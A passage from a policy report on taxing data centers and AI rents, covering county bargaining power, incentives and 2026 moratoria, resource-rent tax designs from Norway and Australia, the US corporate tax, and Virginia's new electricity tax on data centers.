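A mine's equipment is worth little away from the ore, but a data center's owner can install each new set of chips in another state, which limits what a host can demand. The one-gigawatt campus from the first section shows roughly where that limit lies. It earns $8.5 billion a year above its running costs, so in principle a county could take several billion of that without closing it. But when the $26 billion of chips wear out, the company will compare the county's tax with the cost of a new building and power supply elsewhere, which is $14 billion, or about $2.1 billion a year in depreciation and required return. If the county raised its tax by more than that, the company would put its next chips elsewhere, unless it would have to wait a long time for power there.

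That limit is still about 15 times the $143 million in annual taxes in Epoch AI's model. In practice it will often be much lower, because a company with several campuses may have room for the chips in a building it already owns. The company can also keep its site in the county open and leave old chips running there while the taxable value of the equipment falls.

Hosts therefore have more room to raise taxes after construction than before, but much less than a government with a copper mine. Tax increases like Prince William County's recent ones on computer equipment give companies little reason to leave. A county that wants more data centers also has to consider how developers will interpret any increase.

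### Guarantees against later demands

Investors who expect a host to raise its demands ask for promises in advance. The zoning freeze in Frederick County's rejected draft was one such promise. DeKalb, Illinois, agreed that ordinances passed after approval would not apply to the developer without its consent, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The city also halved the project's electricity tax for 20 years. Kansas law gives data centers costing more than $250 million a 20-year sales tax exemption.

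Such guarantees can be worth more to a developer than the taxes. If fear of later demands raised the return investors require on the $40 billion campus from 10% to 11%, the campus would need to earn another $400 million a year, almost three times the annual tax bill in Epoch's model. A county that removes this risk should therefore expect a payment or a smaller tax break in return. Many contracts give the developer both the guarantee and the tax break.

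A guarantee also limits the host's freedom to govern. If a frozen rule on noise or backup generators turns out to be too weak, officials may have to wait years to fix it. A freeze that lasted until the chips were first replaced would protect most of the initial investment. The full sales tax exemption in Amazon's 2014 agreement with Ohio could last much longer, through 2055, which is long enough for about eight generations of chips. Ohio first estimated the cost at $77 million, but the exemption also covers expansions, with no limit on the amount invested. A researcher at Policy Matters Ohio, an advocacy group that opposes the subsidies, told Bloomberg Tax that the cost could reach 20 times that estimate.

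### Do incentives decide where data centers go?

A host can safely refuse a tax break if the developer would come anyway. Bahar and Wright found that incentives equaled about 2% of construction spending in the median county with hyperscale centers and 62% in the median county with colocation centers, which rent out space. They conclude that power, land and fiber determine where hyperscale centers go, and that tax breaks may matter more for colocation. If so, incentives most influence the facilities that create the fewest jobs.

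Both percentages are imprecise. Bahar and Wright took the annual cost of incentives in ten states, divided each state's total among the counties in their sample, and added up ten years of each county's share. They estimated investment at $1,500 per square foot of building. A county with one small rented facility could show a very high percentage because the method assigned it too much of the state's total.

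The 2% looks too low. In JLARC's figures for a typical Virginia data center, the sales tax saving on the first set of equipment is roughly 4–5% of the cost of building and equipping the center, and the owner saves again at each replacement. In the representative Atlanta complex, sales and property tax breaks over ten years come to about 8% of the owner's total spending, including replacement equipment.

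A saving of that size can still matter less than a short delay in getting power. At a 6% sales tax rate, exempting $26 billion of chips saves $1.6 billion. A finished campus loses that much in two months if it sits idle, so a company would give up the exemption on its first chips to get power three months earlier. In 2020 Virginia made its exemption easier to get in economically distressed areas, lowering the requirements from 50 jobs and $150 million of investment to 10 jobs and $75 million. Very few data centers have qualified since because, according to JLARC, many of these counties lack the large, flat plots near high-voltage transmission lines that data centers need.

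Several researchers have estimated how often an incentive changes a company's decision:

| Evidence | Incentive | Share of projects it attracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 estimates from earlier American research | typical business incentives | 2–25% |
| Justice and Shepherd | Georgia's data center exemption | 30% |
| Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation | Ohio's data center exemption | about a third |
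| Slattery | large subsidy deals, if every state stopped | about half |

Slattery's estimate is higher partly because it covers large packages for companies that were weighing two or more states, where money is most likely to affect the choice. The Ohio foundation represents businesses that want to keep the exemption, though its figure is close to Georgia's. Company representatives told JLARC that Virginia's exemption was a key consideration, but they had a strong incentive to say so. JLARC also notes that northern New Jersey, which like California has no exemption, is a small market for a place so close to Wall Street. High land and power prices may be part of the reason.

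The estimates suggest that incentives bring in perhaps a quarter to a third of data centers. The share is probably higher for a rebate that a single city offers late in the search, when competition between two counties is strongest.

Preparing a site can give a county more leverage than cutting its taxes. Mecklenburg County, in southern Virginia, attracted Microsoft mainly because it had already identified suitable land when the company was looking, according to JLARC. That leverage weakens if many counties prepare sites, because the sites are no longer scarce.

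### What changed in 2026

Local opposition now leaves developers fewer places to build. According to Bahar and Wright, more than 100 communities have adopted moratoria, and state legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists tracked 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026, six from 2025 and two from 2024. Fourteen were moratoria and 23 were zoning ordinances, many of which require a public hearing for each project. Before this wave, opponents had already blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in a few months of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures quoted in NCRC's *The Local Costs of the AI Boom*.

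On June 2, 2026, Monterey Park, California, became the first American city to permanently ban data centers by ballot, with 86% of voters in favor. Bans have not always survived a challenge. Lordstown, Ohio, replaced its ban with a six-month moratorium after a developer sued. In Maryland, the state Supreme Court blocked a referendum on Frederick County's data center zone.

New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year, the first statewide moratorium (Associated Press, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The legislature had already passed its own bill for a one-year pause, but Hochul acted by executive order (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). Business groups say the pause could hurt the state's economy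 (Hughes and Chayes, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, 2026). Hochul plans to use the year to write rules on who pays for the grid, create a framework for payments to localities, and seek repeal of the sales tax exemption (Governor Kathy Hochul's office, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*).

When a community bans data centers, most of the gain in bargaining power goes to other places. If County B in the example bans them, County A has no rival and can keep the full 100, while County B gets none of it but avoids the noise and the strain on its grid. The ban is a good outcome for County B only if its residents think hosting would leave them worse off. A town that instead pauses projects temporarily, and uses the time to write zoning rules and decide its price, can still host one afterwards.

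Port Washington, Wisconsin, strengthened its bargaining position in April, when 66% of voters approved a measure requiring a public vote before the city can offer a data center developer any tax incentive. A mayor can refuse a tax break more convincingly when voters must approve it. But a developer with a similar site elsewhere may not wait for the vote.

Several states are reconsidering their exemptions. Ohio's legislators voted in 2025 to end the state's exemption for future data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal, citing competition with other states. The National Taxpayers Union notes that DeWine has since paused new exemptions. Michigan's legislators are considering repeal less than two years after they created their exemption. The consultancy TIP Strategies (2026) expects Texas to reduce its incentives and make developers pay for grid connections. In Virginia, a state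 group is due to recommend by December 15 how to collect revenue directly from the industry, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. Each repeal lowers the risk that the next state to repeal will lose projects, because companies have fewer generous states to choose from.

### Remedies, and the case against each

A state can set minimum terms that no county may undercut. If a state required the host in the two-county example to keep at least 60, bidding would stop at 40. New York's planned framework could become such a floor. Pennsylvania has taken a smaller step by requiring data centers to provide information about energy costs, hiring and environmental protection to qualify for some state tax incentives. The main objection to a floor is that the developer can build in another state. A floor also hurts counties with poor sites, which may have only a low tax rate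 to offer. And state legislators do not always side with hosts. Texas, for example, barred local governments from requiring community benefit agreements.

Agreements between states can limit competition across state lines. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop paying companies to move existing jobs across their border around Kansas City. A new data center moves no existing jobs, so a similar pact for data centers would have to cover new investment, which is more valuable to states and harder to give up. Slattery expects any such agreement to be hard to sustain because the losses would be uneven. Without subsidies, many states in the Midwest and South would lose most of the companies they had attracted, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep theirs or gain more. A Columbus official, quoted by the Mercatus Center, defended a local tax break, saying the city "will not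 disarm" while its competitors offer more. The European Union allows subsidies only in its most distressed regions, but it has a central authority to enforce the rule.

Neighboring towns can pool their revenue so that each has less reason to outbid the others. Since the 1970s, communities around Minneapolis and St. Paul have shared 40% of the growth in their commercial and industrial tax base. Suppose the two counties pool 40 of the 100 and split it equally. The winner gets 80 and the loser 20. If the winner alone pays for any tax break, it will offer at most 60, because above that it would do better to lose. The developer gets 60, and each county ends up with 20 instead of almost nothing.

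The result depends on how the pool treats tax breaks. If the counties pool only the tax left after the break, winning is always worth more than losing, and the bidding again runs close to 100. Pooling everything would end the bidding, but then neither county would want the data center next to its own homes, since it could collect half the money with the data center across the border. Pooling also doesn't help against a developer who can leave the region.

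Auctions of scarce grid capacity would make developers compete with each other, instead of making hosts compete for developers. Utilities usually study large new customers in the order they apply, so a place near the front of the queue is valuable, and much of that value goes to whoever owns the land or applied early. If one developer would pay 300 for an early connection and another 200, an auction brings in about 200. A factory or hospital might be outbid by a cloud company with far more money, and a bidder could buy capacity to keep it from a rival. A utility that received part of the proceeds would also have less reason to end the shortage. Unless the law reserved some of the money for the host, it would probably go to the utility's customers across the region, and the town beside the substation would get the same share as everyone else.

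## Which charges take rent without stopping investment?

A host with some bargaining power still has to decide what kind of charge to use. Governments with oil and minerals have long faced this choice. Some take a royalty on output, while others tax the rent, auction the drilling rights, share production with the company, or become part-owners of the project. The choice determines who bears the risk and when the host is paid, and a badly designed charge can stop projects that would have been worth building.

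### A royalty and a rent tax on two oil fields

Suppose a company can develop two oil fields. Each costs 100 today, and investors need 110 back in a year to cover the cost and a normal return of 10%. The rich field will bring in 150 and the poor field 115, so their economic rents are 40 and 5.

A 10% royalty takes 15 from the rich field. It would take 11.5 from the poor field, leaving 103.5, which is less than the 110 investors need, so the company never develops that field and the state collects only 15. A 50% rent tax takes half of whatever each field earns above 110, which is 20 from the rich field and 2.5 from the poor one. The company develops both fields because it keeps half of each surplus, and the state collects 22.5.

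A 26% royalty could raise more than this, because the rich field would pay 39 and still go ahead. But the state rarely knows in advance how rich a field is, and a rate that suits the best field would stop all the others from going ahead. In the example, the country would lose only the poor field's rent of 5. *Structural Limits to Resource Rent Taxation* (Nassios, 2026) cites Australian economists who argue that royalties can capture part of a resource's value with fairly little loss to the country when foreigners own the companies.

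Royalties remain common because a tax office needs to know only output and price to collect them, and revenue starts when production does. A flat royalty takes the same share of revenue from every project, so it takes a smaller share of profit from the most profitable ones. Some governments therefore raise the rate when prices rise. *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Benninger, Devlin and colleagues (2024), calls this second-best because a rate based on price doesn't account for a project's costs. If the higher rate applies to the whole value of output, a small price rise that triggers it can leave the company worse off.

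### The Brown tax

Under a Brown tax, named after the American economist E. Cary Brown, the state refunds a share of every cost as the company incurs it and takes the same share of all revenue. At a rate of 50%, the company puts 50 of its own money into the poor field, needs 55 back and gets 57.5. The tax halves what the company spends, needs and receives, so any project worth doing before tax is still worth doing after it. The same holds at 90%, where the company would put in 10, need 11 and get 11.5.

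The state pays 100 toward the two fields and receives 132.5 a year later. After deducting the same 10% for the use of its money, it is 22.5 ahead, which equals what the rent tax collected. Because it invests alongside the company, it doesn't have to work out the company's normal return. But it pays out before it receives anything, and it bears half of every loss.

### The resource rent tax

In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a tax that spares the state these payments. Instead of receiving a refund, the company carries its costs forward as a deduction, which grows each year by a set percentage called the uplift:

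next year's deduction = (this year's deduction + costs − revenue) × (1 + uplift)

The company pays tax only once its revenue has used up the deduction. With a 10% uplift, it can deduct 110 for the 100 it spends on each field, and a 50% tax again collects 20 from one field and 2.5 from the other.

The two taxes are no longer equivalent when a project can fail. Suppose a risky field costs 100 and has an even chance of bringing in 180 or 50, an average of 115. Under a 50% Brown tax, the company puts in 50 and expects 57.5, so it goes ahead. Under the resource rent tax, it pays 35 if the field succeeds and gets nothing back if the field fails. Its expected income falls to 97.5, below the 110 it needs. Ball and Bowers, in *The Resource Rent Tax*, called the tax "a penalty on risk-taking" when the Australian government was first planning it. The penalty disappears if the company can deduct the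 failed field's loss from profits elsewhere. The unused deduction of 60 is then worth 30, which raises the company's expected income to 112.5.

Setting the uplift is harder than the example suggests. At 20%, the rich field would pay only 15 and the poor field nothing. At zero, the poor field would pay 7.5 and the company would not develop it. Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979) acknowledged in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax* that a strictly neutral tax would need a separate rate for every project, which would require a lot of information and make investors less certain of the rules.

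Some economists would set the uplift near the government's borrowing rate, with an allowance for the risk that the company never uses its deductions. If the government guaranteed to pay out unused deductions, the company would in effect be lending to it, and an uplift at the government bond rate would be enough. Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, points out that many governments cannot or will not take on the risk of such a guarantee.

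### Auctions, production sharing and part-ownership

An auction can collect rent without taxing profits. If several companies know what the two fields are worth, they will bid about 36 for the rich one and 4.5 for the poor one, the most they can pay today and still earn 10%. The state receives about 41 before anyone drills, which is worth the full rent of 45 a year later. The payment does not affect whether the winner develops the field, because the money is already spent. In practice bidders offer less because they may find no oil and the government may impose new taxes after they pay. *Mineral Leasing Policy* (Emerson and Garnaut, 1984) concludes that the best policy combines bidding with a rent tax, in proportions that depend heavily on how investors treat risk. Data center developers would also bid less for grid capacity in a utility's auction if they feared a later tax.

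Under production sharing, the company pays all the costs and recovers them from a portion of the oil, then splits the rest with the state. Many contracts cap the portion that can go to costs in any year, so that the state receives something from the start. With a cap of 60% and an even split, the state gets at least 20% of output, even if the project is losing money. In some contracts the state's share rises as the company's total revenue grows relative to its total costs.

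State participation takes several forms, and Benninger and colleagues match each to a tax. In a working interest, the state pays its share of every cost as it falls due, so the arrangement acts like a Brown tax. In a carried interest, the company pays the state's share of construction costs and recovers it later, with interest, from the state's share of output. This resembles a resource rent tax whose uplift equals the interest rate. Free equity, for which the state pays nothing, acts like a tax on dividends, and governments usually have to give up some other charge to get it.

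| Charge | Who bears the risk | When the state's money arrives | Collected from the two fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% royalty | company bears cost overruns, both share price swings | with the first output | 15, and the poor field stops |
| 50% Brown tax or working interest | both, equally | with revenue, after the state has paid half the costs | 22.5 |
| 50% resource rent tax | company bears losses | after the company has recovered its costs and uplift | 22.5 |
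| Auction | company | before work begins | up to 41, worth 45 a year later |
| Production sharing | mostly the company | some from the first output, more once costs are recovered | depends on the contract |

The IMF's *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012) favors combining a royalty, a rent tax and the ordinary corporate income tax in many developing countries. The royalty brings in money early and is hard to avoid, while the rent tax takes more from the most profitable projects. In the example, a 2% royalty that companies can deduct from the 50% rent tax raises the total from 22.5 to about 25, and both fields still go ahead. A royalty above 4.3% would stop investment in the poor field.

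### Shifted profits and changed rules

A rent tax gives a company a reason to report less profit. The company can sell its output cheaply to an affiliate in a low-tax country, or borrow from its parent at a high interest rate. Resource rent taxes usually disallow interest deductions, which removes the tax benefit of the loan. Underpriced sales are harder to police when the product has no public price.

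Governments also change the rules. Suppose the state raises its rate from 50% to 60% after the company has built the poor field. Under a resource rent tax, the higher rate applies only to the surplus above 110, so the company still keeps 112. Under a Brown tax, the state refunded half the cost but now takes 60% of the revenue, so the company keeps 46, less than the 50 it put in. Investors who don't trust the government to keep a Brown tax's rate steady will therefore demand a higher return before they build.

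### Norway

Norway comes close to having a Brown tax. According to *The petroleum tax system* on Norskpetroleum, the country's official petroleum information site, oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, for a total of 78% of each extra krone of profit. Since 2022 they have deducted investments in full from the profit subject to the special tax in the year they make them. If a company has too little profit to use its deductions, the state pays it the special-tax value of the loss the following year.

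Norway's special petroleum tax allows no deduction for financing costs. A Petroleum Price Council can set the price that companies must use in their tax returns, so they can't lower their tax by selling oil cheaply to an affiliate. The authorities estimate oil companies' tax payments at about NOK 374 billion for 2025.

Before 2022, petroleum companies in Norway deducted investments over several years and received an uplift to make up for the delay. The government thought the uplift could reward investments that were not worthwhile for society, according to International Tax Review's *Norway proposes cash flow tax on petroleum*. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system* (2021) described the new rules as stricter and more neutral.

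Norway had just shown that a generous uplift can be expensive. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, parliament temporarily let companies deduct 124% of their investments, including a 24% uplift, from income subject to the 56% special tax. Together with the deduction against the ordinary 22% tax, this cut a company's taxes by about 91 kroner for every 100 kroner it invested, although part of the saving arrived over six years. The company bore about 9% of the cost and kept 22% of the revenue, so it could profit from a project that lost money overall. Parliament later reduced the uplift in stages to 12.4%, but projects could still qualify for the temporary rules if companies submitted their plans before 2023.

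The companies accept a 78% rate because the state also pays about 78% of their costs, and because they can't find the same oil elsewhere. A county could not afford its share of a $40 billion campus on those terms.

### Australia

Australia has taxed offshore petroleum since 1987 with a version of Garnaut and Clunies Ross's tax, at a rate of 40%. The country has become one of the world's largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, but the tax raises little. Shteyman's *Small beer* reports that Treasury cut its estimate of the tax's revenue for the 2025–26 financial year to A$1.4 billion, even though war in the Middle East had pushed up gas prices. In *Additional Comments from Senator David Pocock*, the independent senator, who wants a flat tax on gas exports, writes that the tax's designers meant it to raise about 8% of export revenue but that it has raised less than 2% for most of the past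 decade.

Nassios blames the tax's design. It covers only the extraction of the gas, while much of the money comes from cooling it into a liquid and shipping it. The same companies often own the whole chain, so the gas has no market price when it reaches the cooling plant, and its value has to be calculated with a formula. Deductions also accumulate. The Gorgon project alone cost about US$54 billion, though only the extraction part is deductible. At a 5% uplift, US$20 billion of unused deductions would grow by US$1 billion a year without any further spending.

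Low revenue could also mean that there is little rent. Nassios answers that the industry's operating surplus is high, but that figure does not subtract the cost of capital, so it includes quasi-rent as well as rent. Tax receipts during price surges are better evidence. When the world price suddenly jumps, the extra income of a plant already running is close to pure rent. Yet receipts from the rent tax hardly moved during these surges, while those from ordinary company tax rose strongly. Nassios concludes that raising the 40% rate would change little unless the government also widens what it taxes.

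In 2023 Australia limited the deductions that gas exporters can use, so they pay the rent tax on at least 10% of their revenue, according to Victoria University's *The way Australia taxes gas production is stuck in the past*. At a 40% rate, that guarantees the state 4% of the revenue the tax covers. This in effect adds the modest royalty that the IMF recommends.

Australia's attempt to tax mining rents went worse. In 2010 the government proposed a 40% tax on mining profits that would have refunded the tax value of losses. Because losses would be refunded, theory called for a low uplift, and the government chose the long-term bond rate, then about 6%. Mining companies spent about A$22 million on advertising and told voters that the government considered any return above 6% a "super profit". Prime Minister Kevin Rudd lost office within two months of the proposal, partly because of the dispute.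 His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a weaker tax on iron ore and coal with the three largest miners, which let them deduct the market value of their existing mines. The tax raised about A$200 million in its first year, against a forecast of A$3 billion, and Parliament repealed it in 2014.

### The US corporate income tax as a rent tax

The federal government taxes companies' profits at 21%. A company that can deduct the full cost of an investment at once saves 21% of that cost in tax and later pays 21% of what the investment earns. For a company with other profits to deduct from, this is a Brown tax. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made immediate deduction permanent for most equipment, including servers, and restored it for research in the United States. Companies must still deduct the cost of buildings over 39 years.

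The chips in the one-gigawatt campus described earlier cost $26 billion, and deducting that cost saves the owner $5.5 billion in tax in the first year. To repay the cost with a 10% return over five years, the chips must earn $6.9 billion a year after running costs, and the owner would pay $1.4 billion of that in tax. At 10% interest, those five tax payments are worth $5.5 billion today, the same as the first-year saving, so the owner pays no net tax on a normal return over the life of the chips.

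If the chips earn $10 billion a year instead, the tax payments are worth about $8 billion today, and the government comes out $2.5 billion ahead, which is 21% of the rent. The federal government therefore already taxes the AI rents that companies report in the United States, including a large part of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for a single quarter, and tax on that amount at the full 21% rate would be about $16 billion.

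### Where the federal claim falls short

Borrowing turns the tax into a subsidy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain that a tax falls only on rent if companies can deduct investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. American companies can deduct both. Suppose a company invests 100, saves 21 in tax and borrows the other 79 at 10%. A year later it owes 86.9, including 7.9 of deductible interest, and breaks even if the project returns 107.9. Without the tax, the project would have to return 110. The same law also loosened the limits on interest deductions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law*. Some lenders pay tax on the interest, but pension funds and many foreign lenders do not.

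Companies can also earn their rent abroad. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the software or the model, it can charge the American business for using them and leave the data center with little more than a normal return. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which AI rents make up about an eighth of output and varies the share of AI's intellectual property that foreigners own, to find out which taxes still reach those rents. Congress has tried to keep the property at home by charging a lower tax rate on American companies' income from foreign sales of products based on patents and software. The lower rate reduces the incentive to move the property abroad, but it also gives up part of the rent.

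A new company without profits gets no refund. It carries its losses forward without interest, and those losses can offset at most 80% of its taxable income in later years. So the Treasury shares the risk of a failed data center with Amazon or Microsoft, but not with a start-up that fails before it makes a profit. A start-up that rents computing from a large cloud company may get some of that company's tax advantage through lower prices.

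The federal rate can change too. In 2017 Congress cut it from 35% to 21%, which benefited companies that had already deducted equipment at the old rate. A rise to 28% would hurt companies that buy chips today and deduct them at 21%. In the poor-field example, the company would have paid 79 after tax and would keep 82.8 of the 115, but it needed 86.9. Proposals to raise the rate could therefore discourage building now, even though a steady 28% would not.

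### What the largest AI investors paid

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9% of their $315 billion of US profits in federal income tax in 2025, according to Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*. That is about $15 billion, when 21% would have been $66 billion. Gardner works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which favors higher taxes on corporations, but the figures come from the companies' annual reports. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, list the main tax breaks:

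| Tax break | Saving in 2025, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Faster deduction of equipment | 15.3 |
| Immediate deduction of research | 13.8 |
| Stock options | 9.7 |
| Research credits | 8.8 |
| Lower rate on export income from patents and software | 4.5 |

The individual savings add up to slightly more than the net total of $51 billion because other rules raised the companies' tax. A rent tax would also allow the two largest items, worth $29 billion together. Much of that $29 billion is postponed tax, because companies that deduct their costs early have fewer deductions left later. Some of the research saving is for work done from 2022 to 2024, when the law made companies spread the deduction over five years. That part of the saving cannot encourage the research, because companies have already done it.

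Research credits and the lower tax rate on export income are different, because companies never pay that money back. Stock options are harder to classify because companies deduct the full gain their staff make on them, which is often far more than the cost they report to shareholders, but the staff generally owe income tax on that gain.

Amazon paid $2.8 billion in federal tax in 2025, down from $7 billion, while its US pretax profit rose 44.5% to $89.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*. The tax was 3.1% of that profit. Alphabet has lately spent more on data centers and equipment than its operations bring in. Under a pure cash-flow tax like Norway's, the state would pay a company in that position.

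ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) puts 2025 federal tax savings at $18.7 billion for Microsoft, $18.4 billion for Alphabet, $17.4 billion for Amazon, $13.7 billion for Meta and $6.8 billion for Nvidia. Nvidia saved the least of the five, partly because it has little equipment to deduct. Federal corporate tax revenue fell from $489 billion in 2024 to $424 billion in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations*.

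The postponed tax comes due when investment slows and the data centers keep earning. A company can postpone it almost indefinitely by continuing to invest, as Wamhoff and Gardner object, but it then has less cash to pay out to its shareholders. The greater danger for the Treasury is that the data centers earn less than expected. The Treasury gives up $21 billion in the first year for every $100 billion of chips that companies deduct, and recovers it only if the chips earn enough.

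Since 2023 the largest companies have also owed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits they report to shareholders. Companies calculate those profits by deducting the cost of equipment gradually, without deducting a normal return on shareholders' money. A strict minimum tax would therefore collect more now, but it would fall partly on the normal return. Congress let companies use their faster equipment deductions for this tax too, which is one reason it had no visible effect on the four companies in 2025. The minimum tax does limit Meta's research deductions, at an estimated cost of $16 billion, though the Treasury has proposed relaxing that rule.

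### If AI replaces most work

Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax if AI takes over most paid work, since wage taxes would then raise little. As long as people still do most of the spending, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes and tax rents heavily wherever governments can identify them. They generally oppose taxing computing that businesses use for production, because that discourages investment.

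Rent is hard to tell from a return on past investment. Korinek and Lockwood show that if a government cannot separate the two, and cannot raise consumption taxes far enough, it should tax all capital income more heavily than it would if there were no rent. Only the part of the tax that falls on the normal return does harm. The case for accepting that harm is stronger when a few people own most of the source of the rent.

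Korinek and Lockwood also consider an extreme future in which AI systems own all the capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. People would then live on what the government collects from the machines. Taking more each year would leave less capital to tax later, a problem they compare to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on capital and its output combined equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the capital would otherwise grow 20% a year, the tax slows its growth to about 15%, and revenue grows at that same rate. With another common assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best tax rate is about 11%.

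## What charges on computing have been tried or proposed?

Because a rent tax is hard to calculate and companies can shift their profits abroad, some governments have preferred to charge for something they can count. For computing, there are six main candidates.

| What the charge falls on | How to measure it | Who could levy it | Who would probably pay | How to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
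| Electricity used | utility and on-site meters | city, state or country | the owner, or users if the charge applies everywhere | build in another state |
| Chips installed | invoices, or the assessor's list | county, state or country | the owner | put the next chips elsewhere |
| Chip-hours (one chip running for an hour) | the operator's own logs | state or country | cloud customers | under-report, or use fewer, larger chips |
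| Tokens sold | the AI company's billing records | state or country | subscribers and business customers | run a free model on private machines |
| Revenue | company accounts | state or country | customers, if competition is strong | sell cheaply to an affiliate |
| Public land | the lease | whichever government owns the land | the developer | build on private land |

A token is the fragment of text, often shorter than a word, in which AI models read and write.

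### Virginia's tax on electricity

In June 2026 Virginia approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it the first of its kind. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per megawatt-hour, from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. Whoever holds the utility account owes the tax. Operators can't avoid it by generating their own power, because that power is taxed too. Buildings used mainly for internet access or communications are exempt, which gives operators with mixed businesses a reason to describe their buildings that way.

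A one-gigawatt campus running at 80% of capacity would pay $77 million a year under the new tax. It would save about four times as much from the sales tax exemption on equipment, which the legislature kept: $312 million a year, assuming a 6% rate and $26 billion of chips bought every five years. Aton reports that the exemption is worth nearly $2 billion a year statewide. The new tax can bring in at most $600 million.

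Data centers reach that cap when they together use 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts. The state returns any revenue above the cap to the operators in proportion to what each paid. If consumption rose to 80 billion kilowatt-hours, the effective rate would fall to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that a state which relies on this money gains a financial interest in having more data centers built. The cap limits that interest because the state keeps no additional revenue from the tax once consumption passes that level.

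Scott (2026) reports in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that the state expected about $100 million from the tax for July and August but received about $26 million. That sum implies an average load of only 1.6 gigawatts, which is implausibly low for what the National Law Review (2026) calls the largest data center market in the world. Late or missing payments seem a more likely explanation than a forecast four times too high. Kutner (2026) reports in *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* that officials are "optimistic" about reaching $600 million. To do so, they would need to collect about $57 million a month for the rest of the fiscal year, and they have collected about $13 million a month so far.

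The state Senate had earlier proposed charging for backup generators instead, at $35 to $45 per kilowatt of diesel capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Unlike the electricity tax, this fee would have given owners a reason to buy cleaner generators, because the rate would have depended partly on emission standards. *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, a post on the Virginia opinion blog Bacon's Rebellion, objects that a data center with its own power supply pays the same rate as one straining the public grid.

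The account holder may pass the tax on to others. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), another law firm's note, advises operators and customers to check how their contracts allocate the tax. A landlord whose leases pass on utility charges can charge the tax to its tenants. A cloud company that owns its building will find it harder to pass the tax on to customers, because most of its competitors' computing is in states without the tax.

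### City fees and ordinary sales taxes

Cities can charge for electricity through a franchise fee, which a utility pays for running its lines along public streets and normally adds to customers' bills. Cedar Rapids collects this fee on data centers through Alliant Energy and has agreed to return 75% of it to the developer QTS for 20 years, The Gazette reports.

DeKalb, Illinois, has halved its municipal electricity tax for a data center developer, starting two years after the site gets power, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Illinois law caps these taxes at about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the largest users, so a one-gigawatt campus would owe at most about $21 million a year, or half that with the discount.

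Minnesota raised money by ending its general sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity, a change that the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* recommends to other states. At the state rate of 6.875%, the $594 million annual energy bill of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt campus would yield $41 million a year. Revenue also rises with the price of electricity, so the state collects more if demand from data centers pushes that price up.

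A federal law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, makes large computing customers pay the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). This should keep those costs off other customers' bills, but the law only recovers costs and does not share rents.

### Taxes on the chips

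Chips cost far more than the power they use, so a charge on chips can raise more than a charge on power. Washington State stopped exempting replacement servers from sales tax on July 1, 2026 (Plautz 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). At the state's 6.5% rate, replacing $26 billion of chips every five years would raise about $340 million a year, not counting local sales taxes. But the tax is due when owners replace their chips, which is also when they can most easily move. New data centers keep their exemption, so a growing company can avoid the tax by putting its next chips in a new building.

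A county would rather have an annual tax on equipment, like the one that Frederick County's developer promised to support in the rejected agreement. At Loudoun County's rate of $4.15 per $100 of value, a campus with $26 billion of chips, spread evenly from new to four years old, would pay about $650 million a year if assessors reduced the chips' value by a fifth of the purchase price each year. It would pay less if they wrote the chips down faster. Even half that sum would far exceed anything a host has won by negotiating, and the money would go to the county instead of the state.

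Maine was the only state to repeal all its data center subsidies in 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and forty states have some kind of subsidy. Arizona's pause on data center tax credits will last three years, ION Analytics (2026) reports. Indiana's House passed a bill that would make data centers pay their host municipalities 1% of the taxes they avoid each year, according to McWard's (2026) *VT Data Center Overview*, a presentation to Vermont legislators. Under that rule, the representative Atlanta complex described earlier would pay about $1.4 million in the first year and $0.3 million in a typical later year.

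### Tokens and revenue

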